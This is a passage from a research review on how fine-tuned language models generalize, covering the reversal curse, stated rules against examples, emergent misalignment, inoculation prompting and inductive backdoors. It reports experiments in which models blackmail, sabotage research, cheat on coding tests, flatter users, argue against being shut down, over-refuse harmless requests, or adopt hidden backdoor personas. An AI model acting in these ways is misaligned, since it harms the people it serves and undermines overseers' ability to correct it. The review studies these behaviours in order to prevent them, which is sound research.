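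The joint runs are evidence against the idea that the earlier rule gets in the way. A model that trains on all four groups from the start has no earlier rule to revise, so it should separate 14 from 28 more easily. Yet joint training gave lower averages in 13 of the 14 comparisons. It may even have had more training on the stage-two data, since the paper's schedule gives it 300 updates against 150 for two-stage training, although another passage says the numbers were equal. More likely, multiples of 4 are hard to tell from other even numbers with so few examples. Park and Choi suggest that learning the broad rule first gives the model something useful to build on. This doesn't hold for every model, since joint training did better at all ten checkpoints of two OLMo models that they trained with LoRA.

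In another experiment, they included numbers such as 10 and 20 among the multiples of 5. Accuracy on that group then generally fell further after stage two. This is consistent with surface similarity, because many numbers in the group were now even, but also with a shared state. Some of the new numbers, such as 20, are also multiples of 4, which makes the labels contradictory. Park and Choi acknowledge that the models may have grouped the numbers into odd and even, and that accuracy can't show which grouping a model uses.

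Stage one may not have taught a rule about even numbers. Its labels also fit the rule "multiples of 3 are negative and everything else is positive", which makes 14, 25 and 28 all positive. The multiples-of-4 group includes 12 and 24, which would be negative under this rule but positive under a rule for even numbers. Scoring 12 and 28 separately after stage one would help show which rule the models had learned, but Park and Choi score them together.

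The researchers examined the internal activity of five of the models and found that numbers like 14 and 28 produced relatively similar activity, which became less similar once stage two began. However, they didn't alter this activity to test whether it caused the answers. *Lifted Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, which proposes a closely related idea, also reports that models generalize too early and then have trouble splitting a group when the data contain nested rules and exceptions.

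A better test would use an exception that doesn't resemble the rest of its group. Stage one could make multiples of 3 or 7 positive, and stage two could make multiples of 9 negative. The last digit doesn't distinguish any of these groups, so 33 looks no more like 27 than 77 does. If accuracy still fell more on numbers like 33 than on numbers like 77, a shared rule would explain the difference much better than surface similarity.

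## Training on stated rules and training on examples

Park and Choi taught their exception entirely through labelled numbers, and the models had trouble learning where it stopped. Another approach is to train on a statement of the rule, such as "multiples of 4 are negative". The model then has to apply the rule to individual cases without seeing it in the prompt, and models are often bad at this. They are sometimes better at the opposite task, stating a rule after training only on examples of it.

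### Facts that work in one direction

The best-known failure is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" doesn't learn "B is A". *The Reversal Curse* (2023) demonstrated it with invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that gave the name first, 30 that gave the description first, and 30 that appeared in both orders. Each fact came in 30 wordings.

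When a question followed the order used in training, the largest GPT-3 model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was 0.1% or less, and the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Including facts in both orders, to show the model that such sentences can be reversed, didn't help, and neither did a dataset more than ten times larger.

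If the prompt contains "A is B", models can easily work out that B is A, so they don't lack the logic. Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-4's knowledge of real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appears in GPT-4's training data.

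The training method is at least partly responsible for models' failure to reverse facts they have learned. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model pretrained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama, which predicts text from left to right. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This also greatly improved performance on reversals.

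### The same facts in the prompt

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning on a set of facts with putting those facts in the prompt. The experiments mostly used Gemini 1.5 Flash and nonsense words, so that the model couldn't already know the answers. One training sentence was "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test was whether the model preferred "glon are less dangerous than femp" to the opposite claim. Other tests required syllogisms, such as concluding that all troff are yomp from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon".

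With Berglund and colleagues' whole celebrity dataset in the prompt, the model answered the reversed questions almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, although guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. It scored below chance because it had learned a shortcut of always choosing names that had come at the end of a training sentence, whatever the question.

Fine-tuning did better than guessing on syllogisms, but this may also have been a shortcut. A model that has learned to associate X with Y and Y with Z may link X to Z without any logic. This works when both statements begin with "all" but fails with "some". For example, some even numbers are multiples of 3 and some multiples of 3 are odd, but no even number is odd. A model that links X to Z in both cases is applying a rule without its condition. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this shortcut as a reason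 why the prompt gave much better results than fine-tuning.

The largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short documents, again with nonsense words. Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts supported the same answer. For example, learning that eagles have wings could help a model classify them as birds even if it had read only that "birds include eagles". Putting documents in the prompt still worked better overall, although the prompt contained only an eighth of them. When the training data stated only which larger category a category belonged to, neither method did well on the facts that followed from this.

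To address this, the researchers had a language model read the training data and write out what followed from it. Some of the additions rephrased or reversed single sentences, and others combined facts from different documents. Fine-tuning on the expanded data worked much better than ordinary fine-tuning and often better than putting the training data in the prompt. But the additions can include the same reversals used in the test. Stating the consequences makes them easier to learn, but the results don't show that the fine-tuned model has become any better at inferring them itself.

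A smaller experiment used a procedure instead of facts. "Derivatoids" are an invented operation that resembles taking a derivative. An exponential such as $5^x$ becomes $x^5$, while a polynomial term $cx^e$ becomes $(c+e)x^{e+2}$, so $x^5$ becomes $6x^7$. The sine becomes a made-up function called "meep". A product $uv$ becomes $vu + du\,dv$, where $du$ and $dv$ are the derivatoids of its parts:

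$$5^x \sin x \;\to\; \sin x \cdot 5^x + x^5\,\text{meep}(x)$$

The model had to learn these rules from examples, without seeing them stated in words. With only a few examples, prompting generally worked better than fine-tuning. Both methods did about as well on new combinations of function types as on familiar ones, which suggests that the model had learned each type separately. However, the score measured how much text an answer shared with the correct one, so a model could get credit for copying the text that doesn't change.

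Derivatoids also require the model to know when each rule applies, since $5^x$ and $x^5$ look alike but need different rules. With eight training examples, the model did better when each answer began by naming the types of function, as in "an exponential function multiplied by a trigonometric function". Putting the same sentence after the answer didn't help, and neither did random remarks about mathematics. So the benefit probably comes from the model identifying the case in the text it writes at test time, before it chooses a rule.

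### A sentence against a pattern

Unlike the experiments above, *Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) tests statements that conflict with a pattern in the training examples. Meinke and Evans fine-tuned Llama 2 on conversations in which an assistant refused to answer questions about injured body parts but answered questions about broken objects. They taught exceptions to this rule by description, adding statements, in 200 different wordings, that the assistant does answer questions about certain body parts. None of the example conversations mentioned those body parts.

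Refusals began with "Sorry" and answers with "Sure", so the researchers measured how far the statements shifted the balance between those two words:

$$\text{effect} = \log\frac{p_{\text{with}}(\text{Sure})}{p_{\text{with}}(\text{Sorry})} - \log\frac{p_{\text{without}}(\text{Sure})}{p_{\text{without}}(\text{Sorry})}$$

Here "with" and "without" refer to whether the models were trained with the statements. A positive effect means a shift in the stated direction, toward refusal for body parts that the statements said to refuse and toward answering for objects that they said to answer. The average effect was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.94. The paper equates this with raising the chance of an answer from 1% to 3%, but its formula gives only about 1.8%, so in practice the model would still refuse.

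The researchers gave several models a second task, in which the examples were short profiles of teachers. Men made up 80% of the teachers in European countries and 20% in African countries, or the reverse. According to the statements, nearly all teachers in a country absent from the examples were of the less expected gender. The effect was 0.52 for the largest GPT-3 model and 1.46 for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. If the gender in the statement started with a probability of 20%, these effects would raise it to about 30% and 52%. A model that fully followed the statement would give that gender a probability of about 90%.

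Simple word matching doesn't explain all of this. The effect fell but didn't disappear when the statements used "men" and "women" instead of the words in the profiles, or when the test named a country's capital instead of the country. The models had connected the statements to related cases, but a pattern in the examples outweighed a stated exception. Model size made surprisingly little difference: the effect was 0.31 in a GPT-3 model more than 400 times smaller than the largest. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may give more weight to statements.

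Statements can be more effective when they describe a procedure and no examples contradict them. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) reports that one instruction in the fine-tuning data can replace up to 100 examples of carrying it out, although models follow an instruction more reliably when it is in the prompt.

### From examples to a description

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can state a rule after training only on examples of it. In one task, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between familiar cities and a place called "City 50337", which was Paris. No single distance identifies the city, and the training data included no familiar city within 2,000 kilometres of it. After training on about 5,000 such items for each of five hidden cities, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average, without writing out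 any reasoning. They could also answer questions about the hidden cities. For example, they chose a typical local food with 57% accuracy when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

The functions task is closer to learning a rule. The researchers gave random names to 19 simple functions, such as $x + 14$ and $x$ divided by 3 and rounded down, and trained GPT-3.5 to predict their outputs. Most inputs and outputs appeared about 13 times each, so the model could have learned a lookup table. But after training, it could write correct Python definitions for most of the simpler functions, which it couldn't do with a lookup table alone. It also correctly defined $x + 883$, which it is less likely to have seen often in pretraining.

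The models could also find a function's input from its output, which seems to contradict the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the curse applies to arbitrary links between new names, whereas a model that has inferred the function $x + 14$ already learned in pretraining that its inverse is $x - 14$.

The researchers think it unlikely that the model remembers only the examples and works out the rule when asked, because GPT-3.5 did worse when they put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt. If it can't find the rule with the examples in the prompt, it probably can't find it by recalling them without writing them out. This looks like the opposite of Lampinen and colleagues' result, but the tasks are very different. Reversing a sentence in the prompt takes one step, while finding a city requires combining many noisy measurements, and the prompts contained far fewer of these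 than the training data did. The researchers also didn't let the model reason in writing about the prompts, which would probably have helped.

The ability has limits. Models struggled to define functions that combined multiplication and addition. In another task, each training item used one of two unnamed functions, and the models were poor at identifying the pair, though better than chance. Models trained on flips of a biased coin were generally bad at stating the bias, although those trained on a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads usually assigned 0.8 a higher probability than those trained on a 0.7 coin did. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

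A model's description of its behaviour may also be correct without controlling that behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models to behave consistently with their own stated rules. This made their behaviour easier to predict, but much of the improvement didn't depend on the predictor seeing the rules. A predictor that never saw them improved from 73.0% to 78.5%, apparently because vague rules had pushed the model towards generic behaviour. *Self-CTRL* also raises the possibility that a model satisfies its rules on the training prompts but breaks them on new ones.

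There is some evidence of a similar effect with beliefs. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) found that training on first-person reactions made Llama, Qwen and Gemma models more likely to expect negative treatment.

### Memorizing first, understanding later

In Treutlein and colleagues' tasks, the examples follow a pattern the model can learn. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), Wu, Das and colleagues started with pairs that have no pattern. They trained models on invented facts such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a token with no prior meaning. Each of five relations had its own token and 100 pairs. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", to teach them what the token meant.

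After 20 epochs of rote learning, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right name for 36% of ordinary questions. One more epoch, on 50 pairs per relation with a single wording of the question, raised this to 76%. The model could then answer questions about pairs it had seen only with [X], and in wordings it had never seen. It could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although the second stage used only English questions.

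After a model had memorized 100 authorship facts, training it for eight epochs on a single fact and a single question gave 76% accuracy on new wordings. More rote learning generally helped as well, and it could help even after recall was perfect. With 50 facts in the second stage, a model that had reached perfect recall after six epochs of memorization scored 89%, and one that had continued to ten epochs scored 98%.

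Two controls make it less likely that the model simply gives the memorized name whenever it sees "Gene Finley". Neither the name alone nor questions about unrelated facts retrieved the answer. The token also mattered, because models that had memorized pairs of names without it didn't generalize. With the token, the model seems to have stored the relation in a form to which the second stage could attach a meaning. Wu and colleagues also found that the model's internal representations of the token became more similar to those of related questions, but not to those of unrelated ones.

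Generalization here means only that the model learns to retrieve a stored answer when asked a new question. It still has to recall each answer, because no rule determines who Gene Finley's mother is. A lookup table can therefore be much more flexible than its training format suggests, and a correct answer to a reworded question doesn't show that the model has learned more than a table.

The second stage can also supply a false meaning. A model memorized 100 mother-child pairs and was then trained on 50 malicious statements about some of them, such as "A is abusing B". This training made it repeat the accusation about the other pairs, though it still answered the original questions about mothers correctly.

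Reasoning with memorized facts was harder. When Wu and colleagues taught the model reversed questions for some pairs, accuracy on the reversed questions for other pairs rose from 0 to 26%. They also tested two-step questions about where a person's mother studied. Accuracy was 14% with no rote learning and after 5, 10 or 15 epochs of it, but 36% after 20. They attribute the increase to deeper memorization, but accuracy on the multiple-choice version was 16% after both 15 and 20 epochs, so the increase is weak evidence. With the facts in the prompt, the model got 95% of the two-step questions right.

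### Training on the reason for a behaviour

A reason may be more useful than a bare rule because it also bears on cases that the rule's author didn't foresee. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They wanted to stop Claude from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing people for crimes in simulated dilemmas. These are the average rates of such behaviour for Claude Sonnet 4 after different kinds of SFT:

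| Additional training data | Size | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

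The assistant acted well in every example in the second and third rows. The researchers got the reasoning by adding instructions about values such as honesty and openness while Claude wrote the responses, then removed the instructions before training. The reasoning appeared in the visible response because they had turned off Claude's separate thinking.

The advice data provide a more convincing test of generalization because Claude only advises a user who faces a dilemma in those conversations, while in the test Claude has to act, often with access to tools. Training on the advice data gave the same result with much less data, and the model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations less similar to those dilemmas.

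It is less certain that the reasons were responsible. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. But an earlier step had already called for responses in line with the constitution, so the unrewritten advice probably contained reasons too. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice or both.

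Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They considered whether a model might just learn to recite the constitution, and found that models that recalled it better also blackmailed less. But the models had been trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and behaviour separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they had evidently not fully connected the statements about Claude to themselves. This resembles a failure of role binding.

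Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained this way, had a misalignment rate of zero on these dilemmas, but that doesn't rule out failures in other situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, looked for the same effect in a much simpler task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 150 mathematics problems whose final answers appeared in a box, then asked it questions about gifts, food, technical help and other subjects. In some training sets, every answer began with the same added sentence:

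| Sentence before each training answer | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same statement, with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Other neutral sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |

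The added statement made a large difference, but it describes what the model does without giving a reason, so the experiment compares examples alone with examples plus a stated rule. At test time, the fine-tuned model tends to repeat the statement before its answer, and can then follow it like an instruction in the prompt. Inserting the statement there by hand made the model more likely to box its answer. Following the repeated statement also explains why the model could learn to box answers outside mathematics without any training on the boxes themselves.

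The neutral sentences are harder to explain. De la Fuente and Conmy suggest that the sentence about "a larger set of problems" may make the model more likely to treat any question as a mathematics exercise. If so, a boxed answer about gifts could come from a surface cue in the model's own output.

Their other two tasks used fuller reasons, with Qwen3.5-4B. In one, a response recommends moving a harmless spider outdoors because it might be able to suffer. A "stripped" version makes the same recommendation, but to avoid mess. Models trained on the moral reasons showed more concern for animals on new questions than models trained on the practical ones. But responses score higher for expressing concern, which the stripped responses leave out, so the models may just be repeating the kind of text they trained on. Comparing what the models recommend would be more informative. The other task taught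 models to argue against being shut down. It had a similar result and a similar problem, since the stripped responses still argued for keeping the system running.

Stating principles may also make a behaviour last longer. De la Fuente and Conmy took two published versions of Qwen3-32B that had learned to avoid murder and exfiltration in simulated scenarios. One had trained only on example responses, and the other had first trained on documents about the principles behind those responses. They then trained both models further on harmless, unrelated tasks. At the worst point, the model trained only on examples had lost 88% of its improvement, and the other had lost 39%. They ran this further training only once for each model, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

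### Stating when a rule applies

Most of these experiments teach rules without conditions. The function $x + 14$ adds 14 to every number, and the boxing statement contains the word "always", which may be why the statement worked so well. All the training problems were mathematical, so the examples fit both "box every answer" and "box answers to mathematics questions". Without the statement, the model mostly behaved as if it had learned the narrower rule, which was a reasonable inference from the data. This counts as a failure to generalize only because the experiment was meant to teach the broader rule.

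In the third experiment in *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on conditional instructions such as "Answer [question] with [answer]" or "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]", which have the same meaning. The training data also included examples of most of the instructions being followed, and they tested the models on the rest. Accuracy was above 80% when the question came first and below 7% when it came last.

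A rule stated as "if B is a right angle, square and add" might therefore be easier to use than "square and add if B is a right angle". Peng and colleagues' theorem entries give the theorem's name first and its conditions afterwards, whereas someone solving a problem starts with the conditions and has to find the theorem. Their worked examples may make up for this. Berglund and colleagues' result is only indirect evidence about a theorem's conditions, because the condition in each of their instructions was one exact question. Recognizing a familiar question is much easier than checking whether an angle is 90 degrees.

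The animal-welfare experiment gives a little evidence that models can learn when to apply a behaviour. All the training questions involved animals, but the model still gave normal answers about programming and science. These subjects are so different from animal welfare that the model could probably tell them apart before fine-tuning. A harder test would include questions such as how to kill a bug in a program, which sounds as if it involves an animal but doesn't.

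De la Fuente and Conmy also tried conditional statements about boxing, but only by placing them at the start of the response, without fine-tuning. Six large open models boxed more answers in whichever category the statement named. They were less consistent about leaving other answers unboxed, and some still boxed mathematics answers when the statement excluded them. The researchers note that this doesn't show what a model would learn from conditional statements in training. To find out, they could fine-tune one model on mathematics problems with "I box my answers to mathematics questions" and another on the same problems with "I box all my answers", then ask both for gift advice. If both models boxed their advice, the conditional statement would have taught the first model the rule but not its condition.

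## When a trained behaviour is limited to a context

De la Fuente and Conmy's model learned to box its answers to mathematics questions and mostly did not box its other answers. How far a trained behaviour extends matters more when the behaviour is harmful. The condition for applying a harmful behaviour is usually a context, such as a subject, a format or an instruction in the prompt. Researchers look for this condition by training a model in one context and testing it in others.

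### A behaviour broader than its examples

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. Afterwards the model also lied about facts, gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% before fine-tuning to 20% after it, and to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

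The training data fit a narrow rule, "write flawed code when someone asks for code", and a broad one, "act against people's interests". GPT-4o had learned something like the broad rule, but the jump from 20% to 65% shows that it had also tied the behaviour to code. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the two are closely linked. If $r_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of a behaviour in the training domain and $r_{\text{out}}$ is its rate elsewhere, models trained with different settings lie close to one line:

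$$\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{out}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. With $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, for example, a model that shows the behaviour 50% of the time in the training domain shows it 16% of the time elsewhere, and one at 84% shows it 50% of the time elsewhere. A lower learning rate or shorter training mostly moves a model down the same line. The behaviour spreads less because the model has learned it less well. Training only the later layers contained unsafe behaviour better, giving a line with a shallower slope.

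In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) kept the bad behaviour in one context by adding a formatting instruction to every training prompt. The models were trained only on harmful medical advice, so they never saw a good answer without the instruction. Even so, they gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with the instruction and at most 1.0% without it. The separation was much weaker for models trained on harmful financial advice, one of which gave misaligned answers 16% of the time without the instruction.

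Mixing in good data can have a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained something poisonous, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers gave three of the same questions a marine setting, misaligned answers appeared 1.4% to 8.7% of the time. The highest rate came from a question in which the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. That question isn't about recipes, so the model had learned a condition broader than "the dish contains fish" and a behaviour broader than adding poison.

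### Asking for the unwanted trait

Two research groups independently developed inoculation prompting, which uses this tendency. The method adds an instruction to the training prompts, asking for an unwanted trait, but keeps the training responses the same. It then leaves the instruction out at test time.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems whose answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both traits and applied them to unrelated requests. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered test questions in English but still often used capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, the model still used Spanish but not capitals. The training responses were the same in every run, so only the instruction determined which trait carried over to the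 test questions.

The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that it was malicious greatly reduced broad misalignment from three datasets, one of which expressed only strange tastes in art and music. Even without the instruction, the models still showed the narrow behaviours they had been trained on, such as writing insecure code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four datasets that teach something useful together with something unwanted:

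| Training data | Unwanted lesson | Instruction added in training | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the test shown | Cheat on tests | Make the code work only on that test | Less cheating and more correct solutions |
| Restaurant reviews, rated highly if they mention ambiance | Use ambiance as a cue | Reviews in the ambiance category have higher ratings | Best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
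| Mathematics questions where the user's answer is always right | Agree with any answer | Behave as if the user's answer is correct | Less agreement with wrong answers |
| Persuasive but toxic replies to online posts | Be toxic | Write a mean reply | Less toxicity with four of five instructions |

The restaurant reviews directly test whether a model relies on a surface shortcut. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this, so a model that relied on the shortcut would do badly. Instructions about another category, such as food or shoe size, helped much less than instructions about ambiance. The instruction therefore had to describe the shortcut; a difference between the training and test prompts was not enough.

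Small changes in wording could matter a lot. For the mathematics questions, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt this task to prevent shortcuts and found that the models rarely learned to correct the user. A model can stop agreeing with a wrong answer without learning to give the right one, and the training data contained no examples of correcting a user.

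### What the instruction does

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training responses less surprising. A model told to speak Spanish already gives Spanish responses a high probability, so training has less reason to make it speak Spanish in general. Wichers and colleagues give a simple formula for the change in a trait:

$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{instruction}})$$

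$T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ are how often the model shows the trait without the instruction, before and after training. $T_{\text{data}}$ is how often the trait appears in the training responses, and $T_{\text{instruction}}$ is how often the untrained model shows it when given the instruction. The factor $k$ is the share of the change under the instruction that carries over to prompts without the instruction.

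Suppose 90% of the training responses cheat, and the instruction already makes the untrained model cheat 80% of the time. Training with the instruction then adds only 10 percentage points to the cheating rate when the instruction is present and, if $k$ is 1, the same 10 points when it is absent. If the model instead starts at 5% and trains without the instruction, training can add 85 points.

The trait can also stay low because $k$ is small, meaning the model learns the trait but shows it mainly when the instruction is present. The two explanations differ on whether an instruction that has no effect on the untrained model can keep the trait low. It can't if $k$ is 1, but it could if $k$ is small.

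There is evidence for both. Instructions that brought out more of the trait before training usually worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In a small experiment with traits such as brevity and playfulness, $k$ was close to 1. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. But when Wichers and colleagues told the base version of Qwen 2 to cheat on coding tests, it didn't cheat at all before training, and the instructions still reduced cheating afterwards. If $k$ were 1, the instructions would have had no effect, so the model probably learned during training to use them as a condition for cheating.

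Another possibility is that any fixed text in the training prompts can become the condition for a trained behaviour. Riché and Warncke tested this in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* by replacing the inoculation instruction with irrelevant text, such as a fact about Venus. Across seven setups, the irrelevant text often suppressed traits, sometimes as much as a real inoculation instruction did. The real instructions often suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one.

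Riché and Warncke then replaced the fixed instruction with thousands of rewordings, so that the model couldn't rely as easily on exact wording. This usually restored much of the wanted trait, but often brought back the unwanted one too. The experiments used one random seed per result, and the size of the effect varied widely. For Spanish and capitals, irrelevant text didn't suppress either trait, so the change of prompt between training and testing doesn't explain Tan and colleagues' simplest example. Riché and Warncke conclude that inoculation is real, but that some of its apparent success comes from this change of prompt.

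### How far the trait returns

If the instruction has become the condition for the trait, restoring the instruction should bring the trait back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated Qwen2.5-7B against misalignment from five sets of bad advice. The model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and 48.1% of the time with the original instruction to be malicious.

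This doesn't show that training created the whole effect, since an instruction to be malicious may also affect a model that has never trained on bad advice. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found that an untrained Qwen3-4B accepted no harmful requests by default but 76.1% of them with a malicious system prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes a correction. If $U$ is the rate of the unwanted trait, $P$ is the prompt under test and $N$ is a neutral prompt, the strength of the learned condition is

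$$[U_{\text{trained}}(P) - U_{\text{trained}}(N)] - [U_{\text{untrained}}(P) - U_{\text{untrained}}(N)]$$

If a prompt raises the trait from 1% to 48% in the trained model and from 0% to 40% in the untrained one, the learned condition accounts for only 7 points of the trained model's 47-point increase.

This correction affects Dubiński and colleagues' results less, because many of their prompts were harmless. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious, then tested it with system prompts that asked for honesty or truth-seeking. The model gave many misaligned answers, while the original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not. In another experiment, they trained models on answers matching Hitler's biography and inoculated them with an instruction to role-play an unexpected character. Most of these models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without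 a system prompt, but they nearly always did when the instruction was restored, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without inoculation.

Even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character brought the persona back in some models. Results varied greatly between training runs, and one harmless prompt produced rates from 0% to 90%. With a different inoculation instruction, only prompts very close to that instruction had any effect. The unwanted behaviour need not return strongly, since Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made only two of six models more willing to follow requests for it.

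The similarity between a prompt's wording and the original instruction is a less reliable guide to whether the trait will return than the similarity between the internal activity they produce. For misalignment in the 7B model, Kwon and colleagues found that the trait's return had a rank correlation of 0.67 with similarity in wording and 0.89 with similarity in internal activity. For capital letters, the figures were −0.24 and 0.90. These correlations don't show that internal similarity causes the trait to return.

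The effect also depends on which model wrote the training responses. After GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers written by another model, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned when the inoculation instruction was restored. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, the figure was 11.6%, and related or opposite instructions had no effect.

If every example is inoculated, the model never sees the good behaviour without the instruction. To address this weakness, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, added clean examples, which showed the wanted trait but not the unwanted one. These made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they filled a quarter of training, with varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait. The unwanted trait then appeared less under unrelated prompts in all six setups, and on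 average the models kept more of the wanted one. Repeating the same clean examples with the inoculation instruction attached helped less, so the models benefited from the contrast between contexts as well as from the extra practice.

### Conditions the data never show

A backdoor is a hidden condition that switches a model to a different behaviour. In December 2025, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, by Betley and colleagues, introduced the term inductive backdoor for a condition that the model infers even though no training example contains it. The Hitler persona in the same paper came from training on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for a distinctive format. The model took on the whole persona and became broadly misaligned when a prompt asked for this format, and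 otherwise behaved normally. The training data contained this condition, so the model had to infer only the identity behind the answers. The marine questions are closer to an inferred condition, since their training data contained fish recipes but no fishing trips.

Saxena reworded the formatting instruction to test conditions the models had not seen in training. Misalignment fell from 21.8% to between 10.0% and 11.2%, but remained far above the rate without any instruction. In another version, the instruction required every answer to begin with a phrase about a duck, and new duck phrases produced 15.0% to 23.8% misaligned answers, compared with 17.5% for the original phrase. Saxena concludes that the models responded to meaning, but every rewording kept the same formatting tags or the word "duck", so a model that relied on those words would have done the same. A better test would ask for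 the same format without naming the tags, or use "duck" in an unrelated sentence.

Some contexts also confine a behaviour better than others. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, training each behaviour under 15 system prompts. One behaviour was mentioning goblins, a habit that spread through an OpenAI chatbot after training rewarded creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona. The researchers measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. A behaviour that appears 90% of the time under its training prompt and 30% of the time elsewhere has a narrowness of 60 points.

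Behaviours trained under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other contexts, while those trained under more unusual prompts often stayed limited to those prompts. The further a prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state before fine-tuning, the more limited the trained behaviour was, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Zhao and colleagues explain this by proposing that a default persona influences the model in every context, so training that changes the persona also changes behaviour in other contexts.

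To test this, they trained a model to respond under a playful prompt as it would with no prompt, then taught it new behaviours under the playful prompt. The narrowness of sycophancy fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points, and the narrowness of cheating on coding tests fell from 18.5 to about zero. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, but it has a simpler explanation. The model may have learned to ignore the playful prompt, in which case it couldn't use that prompt as a condition for the new behaviours.

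### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is a common form of this problem. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuse harmless ones that use similar words. *XSTest* (2023) measured this with 250 safe prompts of ten types. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, which keep a model from getting a perfect score by answering everything. These are safe prompts changed as little as possible, so "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person".

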